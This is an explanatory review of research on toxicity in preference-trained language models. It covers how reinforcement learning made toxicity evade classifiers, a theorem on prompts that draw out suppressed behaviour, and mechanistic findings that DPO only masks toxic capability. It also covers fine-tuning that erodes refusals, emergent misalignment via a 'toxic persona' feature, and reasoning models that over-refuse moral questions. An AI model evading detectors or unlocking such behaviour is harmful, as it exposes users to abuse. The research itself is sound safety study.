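Other features of a reply can also outweigh its tone in a reward model's score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied surface features such as length, structure and jargon, and found that reward models and LLM judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The study didn't measure toxicity, but a reward model that overvalues long, well-structured answers might score one highly even if it is condescending.

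### Rewards that favour implicit toxicity

In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when a reward function scores insults higher if they contain no offensive words. They first prompted GPT-3.5 for implicitly toxic replies. Human annotators judged 57% of the replies toxic, and Perspective missed 97% of those. The best of the five classifiers they tried missed 58% of them.

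Researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to give implicitly toxic replies, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that favoured implicit toxicity. The share of replies that were toxic rose from 54% to 59%, and the share of these that toxicity classifiers missed rose from 77% to 87% on average. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model's toxicity harder to detect without making it rarer.

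No developer of a public chatbot would choose that reward. A comparison run from the same experiment is closer to ordinary practice, because its only reward was a penalty from a toxicity classifier:

| | Before | After training against a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies, as judged by people | 54% | 21% |
| Share of these that classifiers missed | 77% | 86% |
| Toxic replies that classifiers caught, as a share of all replies | 12.6% | 2.9% |
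| Toxic replies that classifiers missed, as a share of all replies | 41% | 18% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Training against the classifier made the model much less toxic, but it reduced the toxicity that classifiers detect by 77% and the toxicity they miss by only 56%. Ignoring false alarms, a developer who relied on such classifiers would have estimated the final toxicity rate at about 3%, while people put it at 21%.

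These rates come from a model that was trained to be implicitly toxic and was answering hostile messages, so they don't measure how often a normal assistant insults people. Classifiers can also be trained to miss less of this toxicity. Wen and colleagues trained a new classifier with 4,000 human-labelled examples of it, and the classifier detected 79% of the toxic replies from the model trained to evade detection, compared with 10% for an older classifier trained only on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

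### Can a prompt always bring the toxicity back?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can draw out any behaviour that training has made rare without removing it. They describe a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

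The weight $\alpha$ of the bad component may be tiny. But a prompt changes the weights, because text that $P_-$ would have been much more likely to write is evidence that the conversation is one of the bad kind. If each sentence of such text multiplies the odds in favour of $P_-$ by $e^{d}$ on average, the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. To bring the model's average behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad component's, it is enough to have a prompt of this many sentences:

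$$n=\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

(Wolf and colleagues write $\beta$ for $d$, which has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in RLHF.)

Making toxicity rarer does not solve the problem, because the required prompt lengthens only logarithmically as $\alpha$ falls. If training cuts $\alpha$ from 5% to 0.26%, as in the worked example, and $d$ is 1, the prompt needs only three more sentences. A standing instruction to behave well and the model's own polite replies during a conversation also lengthen the required prompt, but neither provides full protection.

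The proof depends on strong assumptions. Any model can be written as a mixture of two components, but the theorem also requires the bad component to stay bad after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. A real model's tendency to be rude might not meet these conditions, since it could disappear as soon as the user apologises. The theorem also assumes that every sentence has a true score for behaviour, and it guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad. It does not cover systems that filter the model's output.

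Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2-Chat with 13 billion parameters. Nobody can extract the bad component of a real model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. Prompting the original model with text from this copy made it behave badly within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which overlap with toxicity but are not the same. The estimated $d$ was about five times as high for the chat model as for the base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out with the right prompt.

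Even if the theorem applies to every chatbot, it concerns whether a prompt exists, not how often people type it. Someone who wants help with a tax form is very unlikely to write several sentences in the style of a bigot first. For such users, the rate on ordinary prompts matters most, and a fall from 5% to 0.26% would spare them about 47,000 toxic replies per million. The theorem matters more to a developer who wants to stop people from using a chatbot to mass-produce abuse, because those people will look for the prompt.

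## What changes inside a model when preference training lowers toxicity?

RLHF rewards a model for producing fewer toxic replies, but it doesn't determine how the network changes to do so. Training might erase what the network learned about insults from the web, or leave that knowledge in place and make the network use it less often. If the knowledge remains, the model could become toxic again. Researchers have compared small open models before and after DPO to find out which happens.

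### How a network comes to produce an insult

Most language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer represents each input token as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares this total with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the closest matches become the most probable next tokens.

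Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

Training sets the value vectors $v_i$, which don't vary with the input. The activation $m_i(x)$ depends on the residual stream $x$ and determines how much of $v_i$ the layer adds. Each value vector and its activation make up one neuron. GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each.

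If we ignore the effects of later layers, adding $m_iv_i$ multiplies the probability of a token with vector $u$ by $e^{m_i\,(u\cdot v_i)}$, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If $u\cdot v_i$ is 2, an activation of 1.5 multiplies the token's probability by about 20 relative to that of a token for which the dot product is 0. An activation of 0 changes nothing, so a neuron whose value vector points towards insults is harmless as long as its activation stays near zero.

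### Toxicity in GPT-2 before and after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such neurons in GPT-2 medium. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose input is a network's internal activity. They averaged the last layer's residual stream over each of 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, then fitted a single vector $w$ whose product with this average is high for toxic comments and low for harmless ones. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments held back from training.

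The team then searched the network for value vectors that point in nearly the same direction as $w$. One promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promotes "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". Others promote swearwords or sexual terms.

A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains information about toxicity, but not that the model uses this information to generate text. To test whether it does, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one toxic vector from the last layer's residual stream while GPT-2 continued 1,199 of the "challenging" openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The table compares the results with those of DPO. Perspective scored toxicity, and perplexity measures how badly the model predicts Wikipedia text.

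| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe vector | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Subtract one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Subtracting a single vector achieved much of DPO's reduction in toxicity, with a similar increase in perplexity, so these directions affect what the model writes.

For DPO, the team needed pairs of preferred and rejected text. They had GPT-2 continue Wikipedia sentences normally to produce the preferred text. To produce the rejected text, they steered GPT-2 towards toxicity with PPLM, which Welbl and colleagues had used to reduce it. No person compared the texts in each pair, and the team designed the pairs to differ in toxicity, unlike most of Anthropic's public comparisons.

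After DPO, GPT-2 completed "So I'm starting to think she's full of" with "it" instead of a swearword, but the swearword was still the third most likely next token.

Preference training hardly changed the model's weights. Lee and colleagues compared every part of the network before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction, and found values above 0.99 throughout. Even the toxic value vectors were almost identical, but their average activations had fallen. Small changes in earlier layers had added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which reduced the activation of the toxic neurons.

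Many of these small changes were in neurons that are nearly inactive. In GPT-2, such neurons have a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero, so each one still adds a little to the residual stream in the direction opposite to its value vector. Across thousands of neurons, these individually negligible amounts add up to a noticeable difference.

Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the capability for toxicity without removing it, and they suspect this is due to the KL penalty built into the DPO loss. The model's weights are nearly identical before and after DPO, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion because a short round of fine-tuning often changes weights very little, whatever the model learns. They also restored the toxic behaviour almost exactly, to a score of 0.458, which is more convincing evidence.

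### Small shifts in half the neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the improvement comes from the toxic neurons. (Lee is an author of both papers.) They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger base models (Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on the same pairs. They scored the output with Detoxify, so their scores aren't comparable with Lee and colleagues' Perspective scores.

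Their main test was activation patching:

1. They recorded each neuron's average activation in the DPO-trained model on the 1,199 prompts.
2. They went back to the original model and set a chosen group of neurons to those averages, without changing any weights.
3. They measured how far toxicity fell and compared this with the fall after DPO.

Quietening toxic neurons accounted for at most about a quarter of DPO's effect on toxicity in four models. Yang and colleagues estimated this by patching only the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity probe. In Llama, patching lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241, so these neurons accounted for about 3% of DPO's effect. The share was 2.5% in Gemma, 16.5% in Mistral and 24% in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues had studied.

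The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the network. In each model, between 52% and 58% of the neurons changed in a way that moved the residual stream away from toxicity, as measured by the probe. The others moved it towards toxicity, and the net effect was a reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups:

| Direction of the value vector | Activation before DPO | Change after DPO |
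|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Activation falls, so the neuron adds less toxicity |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Activation falls further below zero, so the neuron subtracts more toxicity |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Activation rises, so the neuron counteracts toxicity more |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Activation rises towards zero, so the neuron contributes less to toxicity |

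Patching all four groups of neurons at once reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Gemma and Llama. Some reduction was expected, because the researchers had selected the neurons whose shifts went toward lower toxicity. The more informative result is that this involved about 57,500 neurons in GPT-2 medium and 239,000 in Llama.

### Imitating DPO without training

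If this account is right, it should be possible to get the effect of DPO by nudging the activations directly. Yang and colleagues did this with a rule that needs only the probe vector $w$ and each neuron's current activation. In compact form, it is:

$$m_i' = m_i-\alpha\,|m_i|\,\operatorname{sign}(v_i\cdot w)$$

The rule lowers the activation of neurons that point towards toxicity and raises the activation of those that point away from it. With $\alpha=0.01$, each edited activation changes by 1%. Editing 55% of the neurons, chosen by how closely they aligned with the probe, gave the best compromise between toxicity and text quality.

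The table shows toxicity scores, with F1 in brackets. F1 measures how much the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlap with the real continuations, so a higher F1 is better.

| | GPT-2 medium | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 (0.193) | 0.488 (0.231) | 0.507 (0.221) | 0.496 (0.225) |
| DPO | 0.210 (0.195) | 0.245 (0.228) | 0.191 (0.223) | 0.241 (0.221) |
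| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 (0.193) | 0.482 (0.231) | 0.455 (0.232) | 0.488 (0.225) |
| All four groups patched | 0.139 (0.170) | 0.260 (0.213) | 0.138 (0.209) | 0.278 (0.207) |
| Activation edit | 0.203 (0.183) | 0.216 (0.210) | 0.125 (0.202) | 0.241 (0.196) |

The edit reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more than DPO did in the other three models. It also lowered F1 by 5% to 13%, while DPO hardly changed it. The edit did better than DPO on perplexity. Stronger edits lowered F1 further. Editing 80% of the neurons in Mistral reduced its toxicity score to 0.038 but also reduced its F1 from 0.221 to 0.179.

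Yang and colleagues also tried the edit without a probe. They took the average vector of five swearwords and subtracted the average vector of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "peace". With the same settings, this version reduced toxicity substantially, though less than DPO did.

A handful of swearwords can replace the probe, which suggests that both the words and the probe capture mostly open abuse. Detoxify is also sensitive to swearing. Neither paper tests whether the same shifts would prevent implicit toxicity, such as the advice to count the petty cash. Toxicity may not be a single direction. When Yang and colleagues split it into three directions in GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another.

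The two papers differ on how much the toxic neurons contribute. They agree that DPO leaves the value vectors almost unchanged, works through many small shifts, and leaves the capability for toxicity in the network. Both suggest that the KL penalty may be the reason. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also describes toxicity as spread across layers, after an existing unlearning method worked poorly on it. Yang and colleagues call the harmful capabilities "thinly masked" and expect that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back.

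### Harmless fine-tuning can make a model more toxic

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, such as teaching it a new language or a particular style of answer. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, measured how this affects toxicity. They fine-tuned six small assistant models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers that isn't meant to contain anything toxic. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original weights unchanged.

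Each model then responded to 2,400 prompts, most of them from RealToxicityPrompts, including 1,000 chosen for severe toxicity. A hate speech classifier evaluated the output. Microsoft hasn't released the base versions of its Phi models, so the table has no base rate for them.

| Model | Base model | Developer's assistant | After fine-tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
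| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models became more toxic. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B lost nearly all of the reduction in toxicity their developers had achieved, and Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its base model. The sixth, Llama 2, showed a change too small to be credible, but it had started as the most toxic of the six assistants.

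Some of the increase may only mean that fine-tuning on Dolly made the models more likely to finish a half-sentence instead of responding to it. The developers had also used other methods besides preference training, so the results don't show which method's effects were lost.

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests without making its answers much more toxic, but here too results vary between models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on Dolly raised both the average and the maximum toxicity of a Mistral model's answers to harmful requests. A Llama model also complied with more of these requests after the same training, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less.

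Researchers have traced the loss of refusals inside the network in more detail than the loss of civility. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until it produced no unsafe answers on a benchmark of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless examples, after which it answered 60% of the requests unsafely.

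The fine-tuned model still had an internal signal for refusing that grew from layer to layer, but its signal for complying now grew larger. Guo and colleagues restored 97% of the original preference for refusing by copying the last layer's activity at the start of the reply from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0%.

LoRA limited the damage at first. After 100 examples, 11% of answers were unsafe, but the rate reached 31% after 5,000. Hawkins and colleagues also saw toxicity rise when they used LoRA on 15,000 examples. Guo and colleagues measured refusals, not toxicity, so ten examples may not be enough to restore a civil tone.

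### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Training a model on bad examples from one narrow subject can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance. One version, trained only on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank when someone asked how to make money quickly.

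To find the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the fine-tuning. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see how the model's behaviour changed.

The feature with the strongest effect was usually most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in web text, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

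Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely than a competent assistant to give bad advice, so strengthening it helps the model fit the new examples but also brings out the character's other habits. In these experiments, GPT-4o versions with and without safety training became about equally misaligned.

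The OpenAI team measured malicious intent and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, which only partly overlap with toxicity. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) measures toxicity directly. GPT-4o models fine-tuned on incorrect trivia answers had average Perspective scores of up to 0.24, although their training data was meant to teach errors, not abuse.

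In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" characters, and weakened features for refusal and for being an assistant. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of test questions. Adjusting one feature lowered this to about 1% in the best case.

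Vetter and colleagues also collected human-written web pages that strongly activated these features, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same material did. The form of the examples apparently matters as well as their content, perhaps because a model trained on answers given in the assistant's role learns something about the assistant.

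A stronger villain persona may not fully explain why harmful fine-tuning makes a model misbehave. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that such training can also damage the model's ability to keep different characters distinct, and both effects could occur together.

### Repairing the damage and preventing it

Emergent misalignment seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on 120 examples of correct health advice, an unrelated subject, lowered the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours declined but remained slightly above their original levels.

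The toxic persona feature might also serve as an early warning of misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad examples, its activity rose substantially when only 5% were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The model scored above 0% only when 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad.

A more obvious danger is fine-tuning data that contains toxic conversations. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) use a classifier to flag conversations that may be toxic and another language model to replace the toxic replies with kind and relevant ones. They fine-tune the chatbot on the repaired conversations and then apply DPO, with each new reply preferred to the toxic one it replaced. They report that this works even when the classifier misses most examples of one type of toxicity. But the method only limits what the chatbot learns from the new data, and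 isn't designed to preserve the original model's safety training.

Another method keeps the toxic replies but includes an instruction to be mean in every training prompt. This is meant to make the model connect the abuse with the instruction and behave better when the instruction is absent. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on toxic but persuasive Reddit replies. Four of the five instructions led to lower harassment scores than the comparison method.

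Developers could also try to remove the toxic representations, so that later training has less to bring back. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a form of preference training with this aim. The paper also tests the effect of further fine-tuning, because earlier studies had found that fine-tuning on even a small or largely unrelated dataset could reverse such training.

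### From DPO in small models to RLHF in large ones

DPO and RLHF share an objective, so RLHF may well work through small, distributed shifts too. Yang and colleagues consider this likely but didn't test it.

Preference methods with the same objective can change a network in different ways. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six preference methods, including DPO and PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF. They used probes to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. PPO left the probes about as accurate as before, while DPO made them less accurate in two of the three models. The training data covered preferences in general, not just toxicity, so the models' representation of toxicity might change differently.

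The results also depend on model size. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) tested where in a network subtracting a toxicity direction works best. Subtracting it from the input to the attention components worked best in GPT-2 but had almost no effect in a model with 8 billion parameters. The toxic neurons had likewise mattered much more in GPT-2 than in Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that a neuron-level finding from one model will hold in a larger one.

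Lee, Yang and their colleagues also started from base models and used preference pairs that isolated toxicity. Commercial chatbots go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, and their preference data covers many other qualities. More training might change the weights more, or add further small shifts to the earlier ones.

For large models, there is better evidence that training leaves the capability for toxicity in place than there is for the details about neurons. GPT-4o still had a feature for toxic characters after OpenAI's training, and a few thousand bad examples were enough to strengthen it. That doesn't show what normally keeps the feature's activation low. It could be thousands of tiny shifts, as in Llama-3.1-8B, or a mechanism that small models don't have.

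## How toxic are preference-trained models in the tests of 2025 and 2026?

Toxicity rates vary widely across recent tests. In one, small open models responded toxically to more than a third of the prompts. In another, OpenAI's models broke the company's rules on hate in only a few percent of deliberately difficult conversations. The tests used different prompts and different definitions of a failure, so their rates aren't directly comparable. There is more evidence about open models because anyone can download them and run them without a company's filters.

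### Open models on ToxiGen's prompts

In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) tested three assistants from Meta's Llama 3 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They gave the models prompts from ToxiGen and counted a response as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5.

| Model | Toxic responses | Average score of the 50 most toxic responses | Perplexity of the responses |
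|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.5% | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% | 0.89 | 2.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 37.1% | 0.89 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33.7% | 0.86 | 5.38 |

A hateful ToxiGen prompt is a list of demeaning sentences about one group, and the obvious continuation is another such sentence. Zhang and colleagues call their experiment a "stress" test, which is fair because few people send an assistant such a list. The result shows that these models often follow a hateful pattern, but it doesn't show how they treat users who ask for ordinary help, such as with a letter.

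The percentages are oddly high for Perspective, which missed three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen when Hartmann and colleagues tested it. A model that answered every prompt with a typical hateful ToxiGen statement would therefore have a toxic rate of only about 25%. Either the responses were more openly abusive than the ToxiGen statements they imitate, or something else raised the scores.

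The models may have repeated sentences from the prompt, which would make their responses very predictable. A perplexity of 1.85 is consistent with this, since it means that each token had a probability of roughly 54% on average. Of the four models, Llama 3.2 had by far the least predictable responses and also the fewest toxic ones. With only four models, though, this is weak evidence.

The choice of prompts also affects the measured rate. In a second comparison in the same paper, the unmodified Llama 3.2 model gave toxic responses 26.8% of the time instead of 33.7%, apparently because the test set was different.

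The models were much better at recognising toxicity than at avoiding it. They could identify a slander when asked, but would still write one when the context called for it. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to classify sentences from ToxiGen, it flagged all the toxic ones and only 1.1% of the harmless ones. The base version also flagged all the toxic sentences, but it flagged 53% of the harmless ones. People often disagree with ToxiGen's labels, so the Instruct model's surprisingly good result may mean that these sentences were unusually clear cases.

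### Assistants compared with their base models

Preference-trained assistants are still clearly less toxic than the base models they come from. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* ran seven open models on the half-sentences from *DecodingTrust*, and two of the models came in both versions:

| Model | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts |
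|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.6% | 62.8% | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.7% | 79.3% | 0.66 |

The toxicity probability column almost certainly gives the usual measure, the share of prompts with at least one toxic response, although the paper describes it as an average toxicity score. An average score can't be higher than the average maximum, but on the toxic prompts Llama's toxicity probability is 0.988 and its average maximum is 0.84. On the non-toxic prompts, each percentage corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 1,200 (31 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), as a share of prompts would.

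If the researchers generated 25 responses per prompt, as in *DecodingTrust*, these results imply minimum toxicity rates per response. On non-toxic prompts, at least 0.1% of the Llama assistant's responses were toxic, compared with at least 0.9% for its base model. On toxic prompts, the minimum was 3.9% for the assistant and 16% for the base model.

The improvement on non-toxic prompts is large, but the assistant can still generate toxic text, and it produced something toxic for 63% of the more toxic prompts. One response printed in the paper finishes a vulgar insult, then adds that it can't engage with that kind of language.

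The assistants scored lower than the base models for every kind of toxicity that the researchers compared, including insults and profanity. Their scores for flirtation, which Perspective rates separately, remained relatively high, and some responses to harmless prompts were also flirtatious. Flirtation isn't toxicity in the sense used here, although an unwanted advance from a chatbot could make a user leave the conversation.

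Surana and colleagues published their results in May 2026, but they tested a small GPT-2 without preference training, so their results belong with those from 2020.

### Reasoning training can undo some of the improvement

Many current assistants are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often make one by giving an existing assistant more training on mathematics or code. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested whether this extra training brings toxicity back. They compared ordinary assistants with reasoning models of three kinds:

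- **SFT:** the model imitates written-out reasoning.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model earns a reward for good reasoning, such as a correct answer. The algorithm was GRPO or a variant of it.
- **Distillation:** a smaller model learns from the output of a stronger reasoning model.

All the models were open and had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. They continued the 1,200 "challenging" half-sentences from *DecodingTrust* under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that prohibited toxic content and one that encouraged it. Perspective scored the final answers but not the reasoning. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 41.9 does not mean that 41.9% of the answers were toxic.

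| Models | Neutral system prompt | Toxicity prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistants | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| Reasoning by SFT | 41.9 | 40.9 |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 20.9 |
| Reasoning by distillation | 20.3 | 13.8 |

The SFT models also had the largest increase under the hostile system prompt.

Telling the models not to be toxic lowered the ordinary assistants' toxicity score by 24%, but the SFT models' by only 2%. It lowered the score of the models trained with reinforcement learning by a third, though they were more toxic than the ordinary assistants to begin with. Because this proportional drop is larger than the ordinary assistants', it doesn't really support Kini and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning also weakened the models' response to the instruction.

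The SFT models had other problems that make their rise in toxicity hard to interpret. On simple questions about whether an action was wrong, they refused to answer 83% of the time, compared with under 1% for the ordinary assistants, and their accuracy fell from 59% to 26%. Training seems to have damaged these models generally, and the rise in toxicity may come from that damage rather than from learning to reason.

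In the reinforcement-learning group, DeepCoder, which was trained on programming problems rather than mathematics, became about as toxic as the others. Rewarding correct answers doesn't favour insults, but it also does little to control how a model responds to half-finished insults, which are very different from programming problems.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Kini and colleagues compare one of the models, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR, with Qwen's ordinary assistant. But DeepScaleR's developers started from a distilled DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had built on a Qwen model for mathematics, so some of the difference could have existed before reinforcement learning began.

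Kini and colleagues suspect that toxicity rises when extra training moves a model far from the original assistant. They measured this distance as the KL divergence between pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models on the toxicity prompts. With the neutral system prompt, the divergence was 474 for the SFT model, 357 for the distilled model and 346 for DeepScaleR, compared with only 23 between Qwen's base model and its ordinary assistant.

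The most toxic group did drift furthest. But the distilled model drifted slightly further than DeepScaleR, while distilled models as a group were much less toxic than those trained with reinforcement learning. Drift is probably too crude a measure to predict toxicity. If $z$ is the written reasoning and $y$ the answer, the divergence for a given prompt splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z,y)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid z)\big)\Big]$$

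The first part covers the reasoning, which is long, so small differences at each token add up. A model's reasoning can change a lot while its answers stay as polite as before.

Stereotypes can be expressed without rude words, so low toxicity scores can also hide them. Kini and colleagues gave the models statements containing stereotypes, asked whether they agreed, and had a language model judge the responses. With a neutral system prompt, the share of stereotyped responses was 4.5% for the SFT models, 4.9% for the ordinary assistants, 10.5% for the distilled models and 14.4% for the models trained with reinforcement learning. The groups that scored better on Perspective's scale gave more stereotyped responses.

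These are small models, and the study doesn't show that the large reasoning models behind commercial chatbots became more toxic in the same way. A company can also mix examples of good behaviour into its reasoning training. But the results show that an assistant's toxicity score may no longer apply after someone trains it to reason.

### OpenAI's tests of its own models

Developers of closed models usually publish safety results in a system card, a report released with the model. Kini and colleagues surveyed several system cards, including those for GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and found evaluations of safety and bias but none of toxicity as a separate subject. The nearest equivalent is usually a test of hateful content.

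OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) covers updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each score is the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policy, so higher is better. The image test combines a picture with text.

| Model | Hate, text | Hate, images with text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 0.965 | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.982 | 0.986 |
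| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.965 | 0.984 |

The text test uses conversations based on difficult examples from real use, chosen because earlier models had not handled them ideally. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also ran the models without ChatGPT's additional safeguards. It used their lowest reasoning settings because most people use the models at those settings.

Even on these conversations, the scores for hate are close to the maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on gore (0.765) and extremism (0.906). The newest models seem slightly worse on hate than GPT-5.3, but the difference may be only one or two conversations. Scores of 0.965 and 0.982 match 55 and 56 successes out of 57, so the hate test could have only 57 conversations. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference on hate between the GPT-5.6 models and their immediate predecessor.

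The test doesn't cover every kind of toxic reply. It measures whether a response breaks a policy, and the results have no category for harassment. A chatbot that called a user an idiot without mentioning any group might well pass the test for hate.

OpenAI introduced the difficult conversations because its models already scored too high on the older standard tests to show further progress. It used the same approach for its next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in all the safety evaluations. The one decline it mentions for hate, on the image test, was not statistically significant.

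OpenAI also measured how helpfully its models responded to legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and added fewer judgmental caveats, so evasiveness is unlikely to explain its safety scores. However, OpenAI ran these tests on its own model and against its own policy.

### Antisemitism and the language of the question

Outside organisations mostly test chatbots as the public encounters them, with the company's instructions and filters in place. Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six models: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reported that all six had "gaps" in their responses to antisemitic and extremist content. Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, did worst at detecting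 and countering such content, according to the OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026).

The ADL then tested whether the language of a question affects how chatbots respond. In March 2026, during a war with Iran, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions in English and Persian and collected 800 responses. ADL (2026) reported that all four chatbots were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English.

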